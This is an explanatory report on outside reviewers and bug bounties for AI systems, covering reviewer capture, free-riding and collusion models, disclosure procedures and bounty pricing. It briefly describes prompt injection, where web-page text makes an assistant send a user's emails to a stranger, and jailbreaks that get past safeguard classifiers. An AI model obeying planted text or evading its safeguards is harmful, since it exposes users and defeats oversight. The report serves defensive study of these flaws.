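# Independent reviewers and bug bounties for finding safety and security flaws in AI systems

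## How outside review and bug bounties work

An AI developer has two main ways to get outsiders to look for flaws in its systems. It can appoint a reviewer, a person or organisation that assesses the system and reports on it, whatever the result. Or it can run a bug bounty, a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Researchers who take up such offers are known as bounty hunters, and they aren't paid if they find nothing.

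A flaw is a weakness in a system or its safeguards. A security flaw lets someone break in or steal data. For example, text planted on a web page might make an AI assistant send its user's emails to a stranger. A safety flaw lets the system cause harm or help someone else cause it, such as when a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous pathogen.

### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

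Developers test their own systems and know them better than any outsider does, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this may not suffice. First, the staff who built a system cannot foresee everything that users and attackers will do with it, and close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, the company decides whether its system is safe enough to release, but it has a financial interest in the answer because a late release puts it behind its rivals. Safety staff may then come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside testing by government institutes in Britain and the United States has found safety problems in models before release, which the developers then fixed. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a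 stake in the conclusion, though the conflict of interest they describe is clear without relying on their judgment.

An outside reviewer can fail through capture or negligence. A captured reviewer favours the party under review because of pay, future business, access or friendship. Brundage and colleagues see this risk when reviewers depend on the reviewed company for their income, and when people move back and forth between the reviewer and the company. They also warn of reviewer shopping, where a company picks the reviewer it expects to be most lenient, or publishes only the favourable review. Negligence means that the reviewer doesn't look hard enough, without intending to favour anyone. For example, a reviewer who only works through a checklist will miss any flaws the list doesn't cover.

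Both failures look the same from outside, since each results in a clean report on a flawed system, but they need different remedies. A second reviewer may well catch what a careless colleague overlooked. But if one company picks and pays both reviewers, they have the same reason to be lenient. Even honest, diligent reviewers may have correlated misses, meaning they overlook the same flaws more often than they would by chance, perhaps because they trained in the same places and use the same tools.

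### Appointed review and bounties compared

| | Appointed review | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | Usually the developer, sometimes a government body | Hunters choose themselves, unless the programme is by invitation |
| Who pays | Usually the developer | Usually the developer |
| What the money buys | Effort, whatever the reviewer finds | Valid and new findings |
| Access | Set by contract; can extend to internal records, the model's inner workings and staff | Mostly what any customer can use |
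| Who decides whether a finding counts | The reviewer, though the developer may influence scope and publication | Usually the developer |

The developer still provides the money in a bounty program, but it pays for flaws found. An appointed reviewer who finds something embarrassing may put the next contract at risk, while a hunter who finds the same thing can claim payment. One careless hunter also does little damage as long as others are looking. However, hunters go unpaid when they find nothing. Ellis and Stevens interviewed hunters for *Bounty Everything* and describe them as gig workers in an insecure trade.

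A lack of findings is harder to interpret from a bounty than from a review. A thorough reviewer who finds nothing can describe where they looked. When a bounty brings in no reports, the system may be sound, or the reward may have been too small to get anyone to look.

Brundage and colleagues want reviewers to see training processes, governance records and other material that companies keep private. They write that developers now usually grant such access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and have considerable say over what reviewers examine and publish. Bounty hunters, by contrast, mostly test released products. They can't examine models that a company uses only internally, or the company's safety decisions.

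The largest difference is who judges the findings. A bounty hunter has a strong incentive to report a flaw, but the developer can rule that it is not a flaw, that it falls outside the programme, or that someone else reported it first. Much of the risk of bias therefore shifts from the hunter to the developer.

### The life of a report

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes the usual sequence in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The phases are discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, repair, public notice, and installation of the fix on the systems in use. Microsoft's bounty programme is a good example because its published rules are unusually detailed.

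Suppose a hunter discovers that a Microsoft product reveals other customers' files. In a report to Microsoft, the hunter explains how to reproduce the flaw and what an attacker could do with it. Microsoft then triages the report, deciding whether it is valid, new and serious. According to Microsoft's FAQ, its engineers typically spend about two weeks trying to reproduce the flaw and rating its severity, and a bounty team then decides whether the report qualifies for payment.

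A bounty hunter can go unpaid for weeks of work if the report is a duplicate, meaning that someone else has already reported the flaw. Microsoft pays the first eligible report and treats later ones as duplicates, though a later report that adds something new may earn a partial reward. If Microsoft's own staff knew of the flaw but had not yet released a fix, the first outside reporter still qualifies. By contrast, HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, lets its clients close a report as a duplicate if their own team already knew of the problem, according to its *Report States*. The hunter can do little to check this unless the client shares details, which HackerOne encourages but does not guarantee.

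Microsoft may pay a bounty before it fixes the flaw. The hunter must keep the flaw confidential until Microsoft fixes it, then withhold detailed attack code for another 30 days. Under the terms Microsoft updated on November 20, 2026, a hunter who tries to impose a deadline for the fix forfeits the bounty.

Platforms such as HackerOne add a reviewer between the hunter and the developer, but the developer still makes the final decision. After HackerOne's staff have validated a report, the client can change its status and severity. The software company GitLab, in its *HackerOne Process*, instructs employees to recheck the platform's validation before deciding for themselves whether a report is in scope, whether it is a duplicate, and how severe the flaw is. The client's decisions also affect the hunter's reputation on HackerOne, which rises by seven points for a flaw that the client resolves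 and falls by five for a report that the client closes as not applicable.

The developer makes nearly every decision about a flaw in its own system between submission and disclosure. It decides whether a report is in scope, whether the flaw is new, how severe it is, how much to pay and when to fix it. Microsoft calls its bounty decisions final and binding. A participant who disagrees may ask for one re-review within 30 days, but it is done by Microsoft's security response centre, which made the original decision. Participants in the United States can take a dispute to an outside arbitrator, but the terms cap damages at $100.

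Hunters have more say at the start and end of the process. They can take a flaw to an outside coordinator such as CERT/CC, which validates reports itself and can publish an advisory. They may lose the reward, however, if they go public outside the agreed procedure. Some programmes also ask the hunter to confirm that the fix works.

Rules of this kind establish what a company may do, but they don't show how often it rules unfairly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which hunters complained of slow replies, disputed severity ratings and thin feedback. The paper also examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, and reports that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reports. A hunter also needs a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules.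 Piao and colleagues found such a clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of those that did not.

### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Some of the most contested reports about AI systems concern jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole set of forbidden requests. Many developers add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous ones. A jailbreak then has to get past both the model's own training and the classifier.

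A bug in ordinary software usually reappears when an engineer repeats the same steps under the same conditions. A model's answers vary between runs, so someone has to decide how often a failure must occur before it counts. Under its safety bounty rules, OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of attacker text that hijacks a user's AI agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Such a threshold keeps triage manageable, but it excludes attacks that could still do damage. If an attack succeeds one time in ten and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries it on twenty agents has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of succeeding at least once.

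People also disagree about what counts as harm. In the study by Piao and colleagues, every policy that mentioned unauthorised data access, such as one customer reading another's files, accepted it as a flaw, but only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. Vendors were split on harmful or insecure output, with 10 mentions in scope and 12 out of scope. These numbers are small because only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be infeasible. Meta excluded problems that nobody can reproduce consistently.

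Piao and colleagues also argue that AI flaws are like other software flaws. If customer data leaks, it hardly matters whether the attacker used a database query or a cleverly worded prompt. Many companies seem to agree. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same price scale as for other software. The argument is persuasive when a flaw breaks a recognised security rule, but much less so when a model gives dangerous advice, because the developer then has wide discretion, both writing the rule and judging whether it was broken.

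Flaws in a model are also hard to repair. A programmer can often correct a bug by changing the faulty code, but no single line of code makes a model answer a forbidden question. The developer can retrain the model or make the classifier stricter, but a stricter classifier will also block some legitimate requests, perhaps a student's question about how viruses spread. GitHub states in its policy that it accepts some low risks to keep its product usable. Even after a repair, a model that has learned to refuse one wording may still answer another, and a fix in one version or product may be missing from the next.

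A flaw in one company's model may also exist in a competitor's. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. A bug hunter who wants to alert every affected company must therefore file a separate report with each, on forms that require different information.

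### A short history

Software companies were offering rewards for bugs before the web existed. According to Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs and Money*, the firm Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle in 1983 to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. In October 1995 Netscape offered $1,000 for severe security flaws in a test version of its browser, and a spokeswoman said in The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks* that Netscape would decide which flaws were severe. The rules, quoted in a mocking post to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), already required that the flaw be new and that Netscape be able to reproduce it. Mozilla (2004) made its first bounty payments in September 2004. Google followed in 2010 with $500 per flaw in its Chrome browser and up to $1,337 for the worst, according to Martin (2010) in *Researchers paid for Chrome bugs*. Twitter (2021)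 offered a bounty for finding bias rather than security flaws. For a week that summer it shared the code of the model that cropped users' photographs and invited anyone to look for harms in it. The winning entry showed that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Twitter recalled in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that the hardest part was writing a grading scheme concrete enough to compare entries and broad enough to cover many kinds of harm. Kayser-Bril was more critical in *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, noting that five winners shared $7,000, some 25 other entrants got nothing, and the algorithm was a minor one. Microsoft (2023) opened its first AI bounty in October 2023, Google and OpenAI also took up AI bounties that year, and Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks by 2024.

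Formal models, controlled experiments, field cases in other industries and records of bounty programmes provide evidence on how far a second reviewer or a bounty protects against a captured or careless reviewer. The evidence specific to AI comes from bounties on model safeguards, a well-documented dispute from June 2026, and surveys and company documents on outside assessment.

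## Models of what a second or third reviewer adds

How much a second or third reviewer helps depends on why the first one failed. Engineers and economists have built simple models of four situations: reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, they tend to miss the same flaws, they leave the work to each other, or the company under review pays them to stay silent. The examples use illustrative numbers, not measurements of real AI reviews.

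### Independent misses

Suppose a system has a serious flaw and each reviewer has a probability *p* of finding it. If the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss doesn't change the chance of another's, the probability that all *n* reviewers miss the flaw is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.7, one reviewer misses the flaw 30% of the time, two both miss it 9% of the time, and three all miss it 2.7% of the time.

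Engineers use the same calculation to justify backup parts. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* repeats an illustration by Jonathan Bendor, who imagined a car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. If the circuits fail independently, a car with two circuits loses its brakes one time in a hundred, and a car with three loses them one time in a thousand.

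Each extra reviewer adds less than the one before. If each finds 70% of the flaws that remain, then out of 100 flaws the first reviewer finds 70, the second finds 21 more, the third about 6 and the fourth about 2. Several careless reviewers can also find fewer flaws than one good reviewer. Three who each independently find 30% of flaws will together miss 34%, compared with 30% for one reviewer who finds 70%.

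### Shared blind spots

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, such as a testing tool that they all use and that cannot detect a certain kind of attack. Each reviewer still misses 30% of flaws, but 6 percentage points come from the tool and 24 from separate mistakes. All three make separate mistakes on the same flaw about 1.4% of the time (0.24³). Adding the 6% gives about 7.4%, nearly three times the figure for independent reviewers. (The simple sum is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 7.6%.)

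Hiring more reviewers who use the same tool barely helps. Ten reviewers would still miss 6% of flaws, because none of them can see flaws that the tool doesn't show. Giving one of the original three a different tool would help more. If that reviewer still misses 30% of flaws, but independently of the other two, the three together miss about 3.5%.

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook in advance. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) discusses a DC-10 airliner with three hydraulic systems, designed so that it could survive the loss of any one. A single event cut all three, which was supposed to be impossible.

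Misses can be correlated even when reviewers have different tools and training, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose three-quarters of flaws are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of those and only 10% of the rest, which are hard. Each reviewer then finds 70% of all flaws on average, but three reviewers together miss about 18%, nearly all of them hard ones. The formula for independent misses is therefore most misleading for subtle flaws, and finding those may be the main reason to hire a second reviewer.

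*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures that share an outside cause. Among reviewers, a failure spreads when the second reviewer reads the first one's clean report and searches less carefully. Withholding the report prevents this, but a tool that both reviewers use can still cause them to miss the same flaw.

### Leaving the work to others

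The calculations so far assume that reviewers work equally hard however many colleagues they have. Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed a game in which one person's effort is enough to benefit everyone, but whoever makes the effort is left worse off than the others, so each player would prefer someone else to do it.

Suppose each of *n* reviewers loses *c* by checking and gains *v* if anyone catches the flaw, perhaps because a disaster would damage all their reputations. A reviewer who checks gets *v* − *c* for certain, while one who doesn't gets *v* only if someone else checks. If each reviewer skips the check with probability *q*, the others all skip it with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹, so skipping is worth *v*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹) on average.

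In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by behaving differently, the two choices must be worth the same. This gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*v*, so each reviewer is idle with probability *q* = (*c*/*v*)^(1/(*n*−1)), the formula in Diekmann (1993). The chance that nobody checks is *q*ⁿ, or (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose *c*/*v* is 0.2, so that checking costs a fifth of what a caught flaw is worth to each reviewer. A lone reviewer always checks. With two reviewers, each checks 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With three, each checks 55% of the time, and the chance that nobody does is 9%. With ten, each checks 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%.

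In Diekmann's game, any reviewer who checks finds the flaw. If a reviewer who checks finds it only with probability *p* = 70%, a second reviewer is useful again, but adding more raises the chance of a miss. Two reviewers both check, because each has good reason to fear that the other will miss the flaw, and together they miss it 9% of the time. With three or more, each reviewer sometimes skips the check and relies on the others. The chance of a miss is then (*c*/*pv*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)), which is 15% for three reviewers and 25% for ten.

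| Reviewers | All miss, independent | All miss, a fifth of misses shared | Nobody checks (Diekmann's game) | All miss, with free-riding and *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11.8% | 4% | 9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.4% | 9% | 15% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 6.0% | 17% | 25% |

The result depends on the strong assumptions that reviewers all have the same payoffs, choose without seeing what the others do, and follow the same strategy. Diekmann notes that the game also has equilibria in which exactly one player acts, but players usually can't reach them without coordination. A client could coordinate reviewers by naming one as responsible for each part of the system. Asking for volunteers and then picking one is not enough, because *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that larger groups still fail more often under that arrangement.

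Real groups often do better than the game predicts. *Let George Do It* points out that many large groups have overcome free-riding, and laboratory results support the predicted drop in individual effort more strongly than the predicted rise in group failure.

Holding each reviewer accountable for their own misses removes the incentive to free-ride. If the client compares all the reports and cuts the fee of anyone who missed what a colleague found, an idle reviewer loses money even when someone else finds the flaw. Blind parallel review makes this comparison possible, since each reviewer examines the whole system and files a report without seeing the others'. But blind review alone does not prevent free-riding, because the players in Diekmann's game already choose without seeing one another's choices. Reviewers must also either be accountable for their own misses or not know that they have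 colleagues.

### Buying a reviewer's silence

Free-riding is a form of negligence, and capture needs a different model. According to *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), Tirole's 1986 paper on hierarchies was the first to study bribes among a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In AI review, the principal could be a government that wants the truth, the agent a developer that wants to hide it, and the supervisor a reviewer who can report a flaw or suppress it. The bribe could be a promise of future contracts.

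If an honest report would cost the developer $10 million, the developer will pay up to that amount for silence, so the government must offer the reviewer at least as much to report the flaw. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme. In their model the government gains nothing from it, because the reward uses up all the money that the honest report recovers. But an AI flaw might do the public far more than $10 million of harm, and then the reward could still be worth paying. This defence against bribery fails when the developer chooses and pays the reviewer and the government offers no reward, because the reviewer then gains more from any bribe than from reporting the flaw.

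#### Adding an external auditor

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who use auditors to check a manager. Internal auditors cost nothing but can collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude. Adding an external auditor makes bribery more expensive because the internal auditor now risks exposure. If an external audit follows one time in four, and exposure would cost the internal auditor $8 million, they will want at least $2 million to lie.

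Punishing the manager more heavily can backfire, because a manager with more to lose will offer the auditor a larger bribe. A heavy fine for hiding an AI flaw would likewise make a reviewer's silence more valuable to the developer. In the paper's model, auditors are useful only if they have good information and the manager's liability is high.

The model assumes that the external auditor is honest, but being an outsider does not guarantee honesty. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) studied a principal who cannot commit in advance to auditing. They found that an auditor can be useless if the agent can easily compromise the auditor's independence, even when the penalties for fraud are severe.

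#### Two reviewers who can both be bribed

In their 1996 paper on the prisoner's dilemma, Kofman and Lawarrée dropped the honest outsider and asked whether two corruptible supervisors could police each other. The government sends both at the same time. If their reports differ, the one who reported the flaw has evidence to prove it, so the government rewards that reviewer and punishes the other. A developer with $10 million at stake must now split the money, and can offer each reviewer at most $5 million if it treats them alike. With a reward and a penalty of $6 million each, a reviewer faces these payoffs:

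| | The other reports the flaw | The other hides the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Report the flaw** | $0 | $6 million reward |
| **Hide the flaw** | $5 million bribe − $6 million penalty = −$1 million | $5 million bribe |

Each reviewer earns more by being honest, whatever the other does, so both report the flaw and the government never has to pay the reward. With a single reviewer, it would have had to pay $10 million.

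The scheme fails if the reviewers can talk to each other and agree to lie. Kofman and Lawarrée add that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated, which is a concern in AI assessment because the field is small and the same organisations may work together many times. The scheme also needs someone other than the developer to set the rewards and penalties. If the developer picks and pays both reviewers, those rewards and penalties disappear, and a small bribe to each reviewer is enough to get them to lie.

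Two reviews cost twice as much as one, so Kofman and Lawarrée also considered sending a second supervisor only after some of the clean reports. Under their assumptions, this can fail no matter how large the penalty is, because nobody exposes a false report if both supervisors take bribes. They solve the problem by telling some of the second supervisors that they are second. Those supervisors then know that the first one lied, and can collect a guaranteed reward by proving it.

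Suppose $10 million is at stake, and the government orders a second review after half of the clean reports and tells half of those second reviewers that they are second. The formulas then rule out bribery if the reward is $9 million and the penalty is worth more than $21 million. A reviewer may be unable to pay that much, so the intended penalty is prison or disgrace.

Their model also assumes that supervisors find the truth without effort or error. If two honest reviewers each find 70% of flaws independently, exactly one of them will find a given flaw 42% of the time, and the government would punish the other as a liar. Smaller penalties are fairer to honest reviewers but make bribery cheaper.

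#### Bribes to stop looking

A developer could also pay a reviewer not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include this bargain. A reviewer who accepts it has no finding to hide, so the result looks exactly like negligence. The principal can safely ignore the problem if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information, but a deep examination of an AI model is seldom cheap.

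Evidence that others can check makes collusion easier to handle. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, found that when a supervisor monitors an agent's effort and reports "hard" information, meaning information that can be verified, the possibility of collusion costs the principal nothing extra. A prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data is close to hard information, because other people can run it again. A reviewer's judgment that a model is safe enough to release is much softer.

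A principal may even do better by tolerating some bribery. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) considered a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones. To deter bribes, the principal must pay all auditors for refusing them, including honest ones who would have refused anyway. Allowing some collusion avoids that expense but makes audits a weaker deterrent.

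### Dividing the work

A government can give each reviewer a different part to examine instead of asking them all to examine the same thing. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled several regulators who might serve their own interests while overseeing one firm. In their model, splitting the tasks and monitoring methods among the regulators gives each one less discretion to abuse.

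Kofman and Lawarrée, describing a 1994 draft by the same authors, attribute the benefit to increasing returns, meaning that the gains from a corrupt bargain grow faster the more a supervisor knows. For example, a regulator who knows everything about a firm might extract $4 million for staying silent, while one who knows half might extract only $1 million. Two half-informed regulators could extract $2 million between them.

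The benefit disappears if the regulators pool their information and bargain as one. Laffont and Martimort's result also concerns a particular kind of bargain, in which regulators make corrupt offers that the firm would accept whatever its private characteristics. In Martimort (1999), *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, having two regulators reduces the firm's private gains but also makes production less efficient. Hemsley (2016), *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, finds separation worthwhile when the regulated projects are large.

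Dividing the work also removes the protection against careless reviewers. If one reviewer tests a model for cyberattacks and another tests it for help with biological weapons, only one reviewer looks for each flaw, and the chance of a miss stays at 30%. Both reviewers might miss a flaw that involves both areas. A government worried about both capture and negligence would need to divide the system into parts and assign at least two reviewers to each part.

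### When extra protection backfires

After the September 11, 2001 attacks, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three dangers, and Farnam Street reproduces long passages of his argument.

An added part can bring down the whole system. In Sagan's example, 40% of an aircraft's engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine fails one time in ten, far more often than in reality, a plane with one engine crashes 10% of the time, a plane with two 8.2%, and a plane with three 11.5%. The third engine increases the risk of fire more than it reduces the risk of all the engines failing separately. Similarly, each new guard might be working for terrorists, and each new reviewer with access to a model's inner workings might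 leak or lose them.

The second danger is shirking. People, unlike machines, may try less hard when they know they have a backup. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes a version of Sagan's model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Applying the detection formula to these figures gives a combined effectiveness of 84% for two guards, 83% for three, 56% for five, and zero for six.

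Bunn showed that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed 15 points. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level, their combined effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5%, combined effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there for any realistic number of guards. Bunn also thought that having other guards present could make each one braver, since some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack they could not hope to repel. Reviewers might similarly be more willing to publish an unwelcome finding if they expected others to confirm it.

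The third danger is that people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan blames this for the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, stopped supporting a launch delay after a NASA official reminded them that the joints had a backup seal. The cold weakened both seals. Others attribute the decision to political pressure to launch, or to an engineering culture that had come to accept known risks, so the case does not prove Sagan's point. An AI company could similarly treat three clean reviews as a reason to shorten its own tests.

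Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three dangers at a guarded site. With infiltrators among the guards, security fell as the force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence alone did not make the system backfire, but it left the system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation takes its mechanisms from Sagan, so it tests whether his argument is consistent, not whether real guards behave this way.

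Yellman thought that an earlier article, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had overstated the pitfalls of redundancy. Bunn raised the more damaging objection that no public data showed how guards' effectiveness changed with their number, and that slightly different assumptions reversed the conclusion.

### Who can block a release

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, so someone has to decide how many objections are enough to stop a release. Suppose that three independent reviewers each object to 70% of flawed systems and, by mistake, to 10% of sound ones, and that a captured reviewer never objects.

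| Objections needed to block | Flawed systems released | Sound systems blocked | Flawed systems released if one reviewer is captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 2.7% | 27.1% | 9% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 2.8% | 51% |
| All three | 65.7% | 0.1% | 100% |

With a majority rule, three reviewers let through only slightly fewer flawed systems than a single reviewer, who would release 30% of them. The main benefit is fewer false alarms, which fall from 10% to 2.8%. Requiring all three to object before a release is blocked is much worse for safety than having one reviewer. The term "unanimity" can be misleading here, because requiring all three to *approve* a release lets any one of them block it.

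The rule also affects how much a developer can offer each reviewer to stay silent. Suppose hiding a flaw is worth $10 million to the developer. If any one of the three reviewers can block, the developer must silence all three to be sure of hiding it, and can offer each at most about $3.3 million. Under majority rule it must silence two, and can offer each at most $5 million. If all three must object, it needs to silence only one, and can offer that reviewer up to $10 million.

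Letting any reviewer block a release stops more than a quarter of sound systems, so it is not always the best rule. If one system in ten is flawed, it prevents about 1.9 more flawed releases per 100 systems than majority rule does, but causes about 22 more false alarms. It is the better rule if releasing a flawed system is at least 12 times as bad as delaying a sound one. That seems likely for a model that could help someone make a weapon, and unlikely for one that is sometimes rude.

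A client can avoid much of this trade-off when a finding can be reproduced. Any reviewer may raise an alarm, and someone else repeats the test before the alarm delays a release. This works well for a data leak, but less well for a general worry about how a model might behave in future.

### Measuring what the models assume

How much a second or third reviewer adds depends heavily on how often reviewers find flaws, how often they miss the same ones, and how their effort changes when there are other reviewers. If each reviewer has a probability *p* = 0.7 of finding a flaw, three reviewers miss between 2.7% of flaws, if their misses are independent, and 30%, if they always miss the same ones. The models alone can't determine where in that range a real group of AI reviewers falls.

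Reviewers' reports alone can't show how many flaws remain. Suppose two reviewers each find 14 flaws, 10 of which are the same. If they work independently, the overlap suggests that each finds about 70% of all flaws, so the system has about 20. Together they have found 18, which leaves about two. But they would have filed the same reports if the system had another 20 flaws that neither could detect.

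Bunn recommended using mock attacks to learn how well guard forces of different sizes perform. The equivalent for reviewers is to plant known flaws in a system and record which ones each reviewer finds and which ones they all miss. Such a test measures *p* and the correlation directly, though only for the kinds of flaw someone thought to plant. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also work harder than usual. Experiments in other fields have measured shared misses, and a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the company under review no longer chooses and pays its auditor.

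## Models of paying for flaws that others missed

A bug bounty can check an appointed reviewer's work, because hunters earn money from flaws that the reviewer missed. This works only if enough hunters find the search worthwhile. Economists and computer scientists have modelled how hunters decide whether to search and how companies should set the reward. Examples without a named source use invented figures.

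### When a hunter decides to search

A search is worthwhile for a bounty hunter if the reward, multiplied by the chance of winning it, exceeds the cost of searching. Suppose the reward is $10,000, and a hunter has a 30% chance of finding the flaw and, if they find it, a 50% chance of reporting it first. The search is worth $1,500 on average, so a hunter whose time and tools would cost $2,000 won't search.

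Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, turned this choice into a game. A company offers a reward *V* to *n* hunters, who each know only their own cost. Everyone who searches finds the flaw with probability *q*, and if several find it, one of them wins the reward at random. In equilibrium, a hunter searches if their cost is below a threshold *T*, which is the same for everyone:

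*T* = *V* × [1 − (1 − *qs*)ⁿ] / (*ns*)

Here *s* is the share of hunters whose costs are below the threshold. The fraction is each searcher's chance of winning, which equals the chance that somebody finds the flaw divided by the expected number of searchers.

Suppose four hunters search for an easy flaw, and each has a 50% chance of finding it. Each then has a 23% chance of winning, so a $10,000 reward is worth about $2,300 to each, compared with $5,000 to a hunter with no rivals. If the flaw is hard and each has only a 5% chance of finding it, the reward is worth $464 with three rivals and $500 with none. The risk of a duplicate therefore discourages hunters from searching for easy flaws more than hard ones. But the easier flaw is still always worth more if the reward, the cost and the number of rivals are the same. This makes a bounty a weaker check on a competent reviewer, because the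 flaws such a reviewer misses will mostly be hard ones.

Hunters also have reason to prefer new programmes, where nobody has yet reported the easy flaws. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) models a programme in which each discovery makes the next one less likely but better paid. If each discovery lowers the chance of another by 20% and raises the reward by 10%, the expected payment falls by 12% each time, and eventually a hunter can expect to earn more from a new programme.

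Inviting more hunters can make a discovery less likely, because each expects more competition and some drop out. In one of Gersbach and colleagues' examples, where most hunters have costs close to the full reward, the chance that anyone finds the flaw is 31.1% with two hunters, 29.2% with four and 29.9% with six. Adding hunters cannot lower the chance of discovery when the flaw is hard enough to find, because rivals are then unlikely to take the reward.

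Even an unlimited crowd may miss a flaw. In another example from the same paper, the cost of searching ranges from 25% to 125% of the reward, depending on the hunter, and each hunter who searches has a 50% chance of finding the flaw. As the crowd grows, the chance that someone finds it levels off at about 80%, because only about three people are expected to search. It approaches 100% only if some hunters have no costs, perhaps because they enjoy the work. A company therefore can't show that many people looked for flaws just by citing thousands of registered hunters.

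AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. *Failure got cheap*, a post by the blogger lucavauda, describes a case in which 1,000 attempts with an AI model cost less than $20,000 and found a flaw that people and automated tools had missed for 27 years. At $20 an attempt, a $10,000 reward justifies any attempt with more than a 0.2% chance of winning. This makes hard flaws worth pursuing, but rivals' costs fall too, so duplicate reports become more likely. Invalid reports also cost less to produce.

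### Fixed rewards and the price of a flaw

The simplest bounty pays a fixed sum to the first person who reports a flaw. *Crowdsearch* finds that giving the whole prize to one winner maximizes the chance of discovery for a given budget, though a company that also weighs the cost of the prize may do better with another arrangement. Companies that offer a fixed sum tend to overpay for easy flaws. If the reward is $10,000, the company pays that much even to a hunter who would have reported the flaw for $500.

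A fixed reward can also help to measure security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating a product by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. If a company offers a reward for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can argue that breaking its product costs at least as much as the unclaimed reward.

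The price of buying a flaw in a product puts an upper limit on how hard that product is to break. If nobody claims a company's $20,000 reward for a flaw in its own product, and the company can buy a flaw in a competitor's product for $5,000, it has evidence that its own product is harder to break. Schechter wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase without telling the competitor what the flaw was. That would protect the buyer's commercial advantage but leave the competitor's customers exposed to the flaw.

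The lower limit is less certain than the upper one. A sale proves that someone could find a flaw at that price, but a reward may go unclaimed only because hunters expected too much competition or never heard of the offer. The price is also a poor guide to how much the product can safely protect. Schechter suggested that a system costing at least $1,000 to break could protect $100 from a thief, but not if the thief can repeat the theft ten times. An attacker might be able to reuse a flaw in a widely used AI model against millions of users.

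### Rewards that rise until someone reports

Schechter also suggested raising the reward over time, so that the company does not overpay for easy flaws. Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, showed that this is a kind of auction. The reward rises until someone with a flaw to sell accepts it, whereas the price in a Dutch auction falls until a buyer accepts it. After each report, the reward drops back to its starting level.

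In Ozment's worked example, the reward starts at $100 and rises by the equivalent of $24 a day, so after 14 days without a report it stands at $436. A hunter who already has a flaw could wait another day for $24 more, but would get nothing for it if someone else reported the same flaw first. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of losing the flaw this way is below about 5%. A report of a different flaw also resets the reward, but the hunter can then wait for it to climb again.

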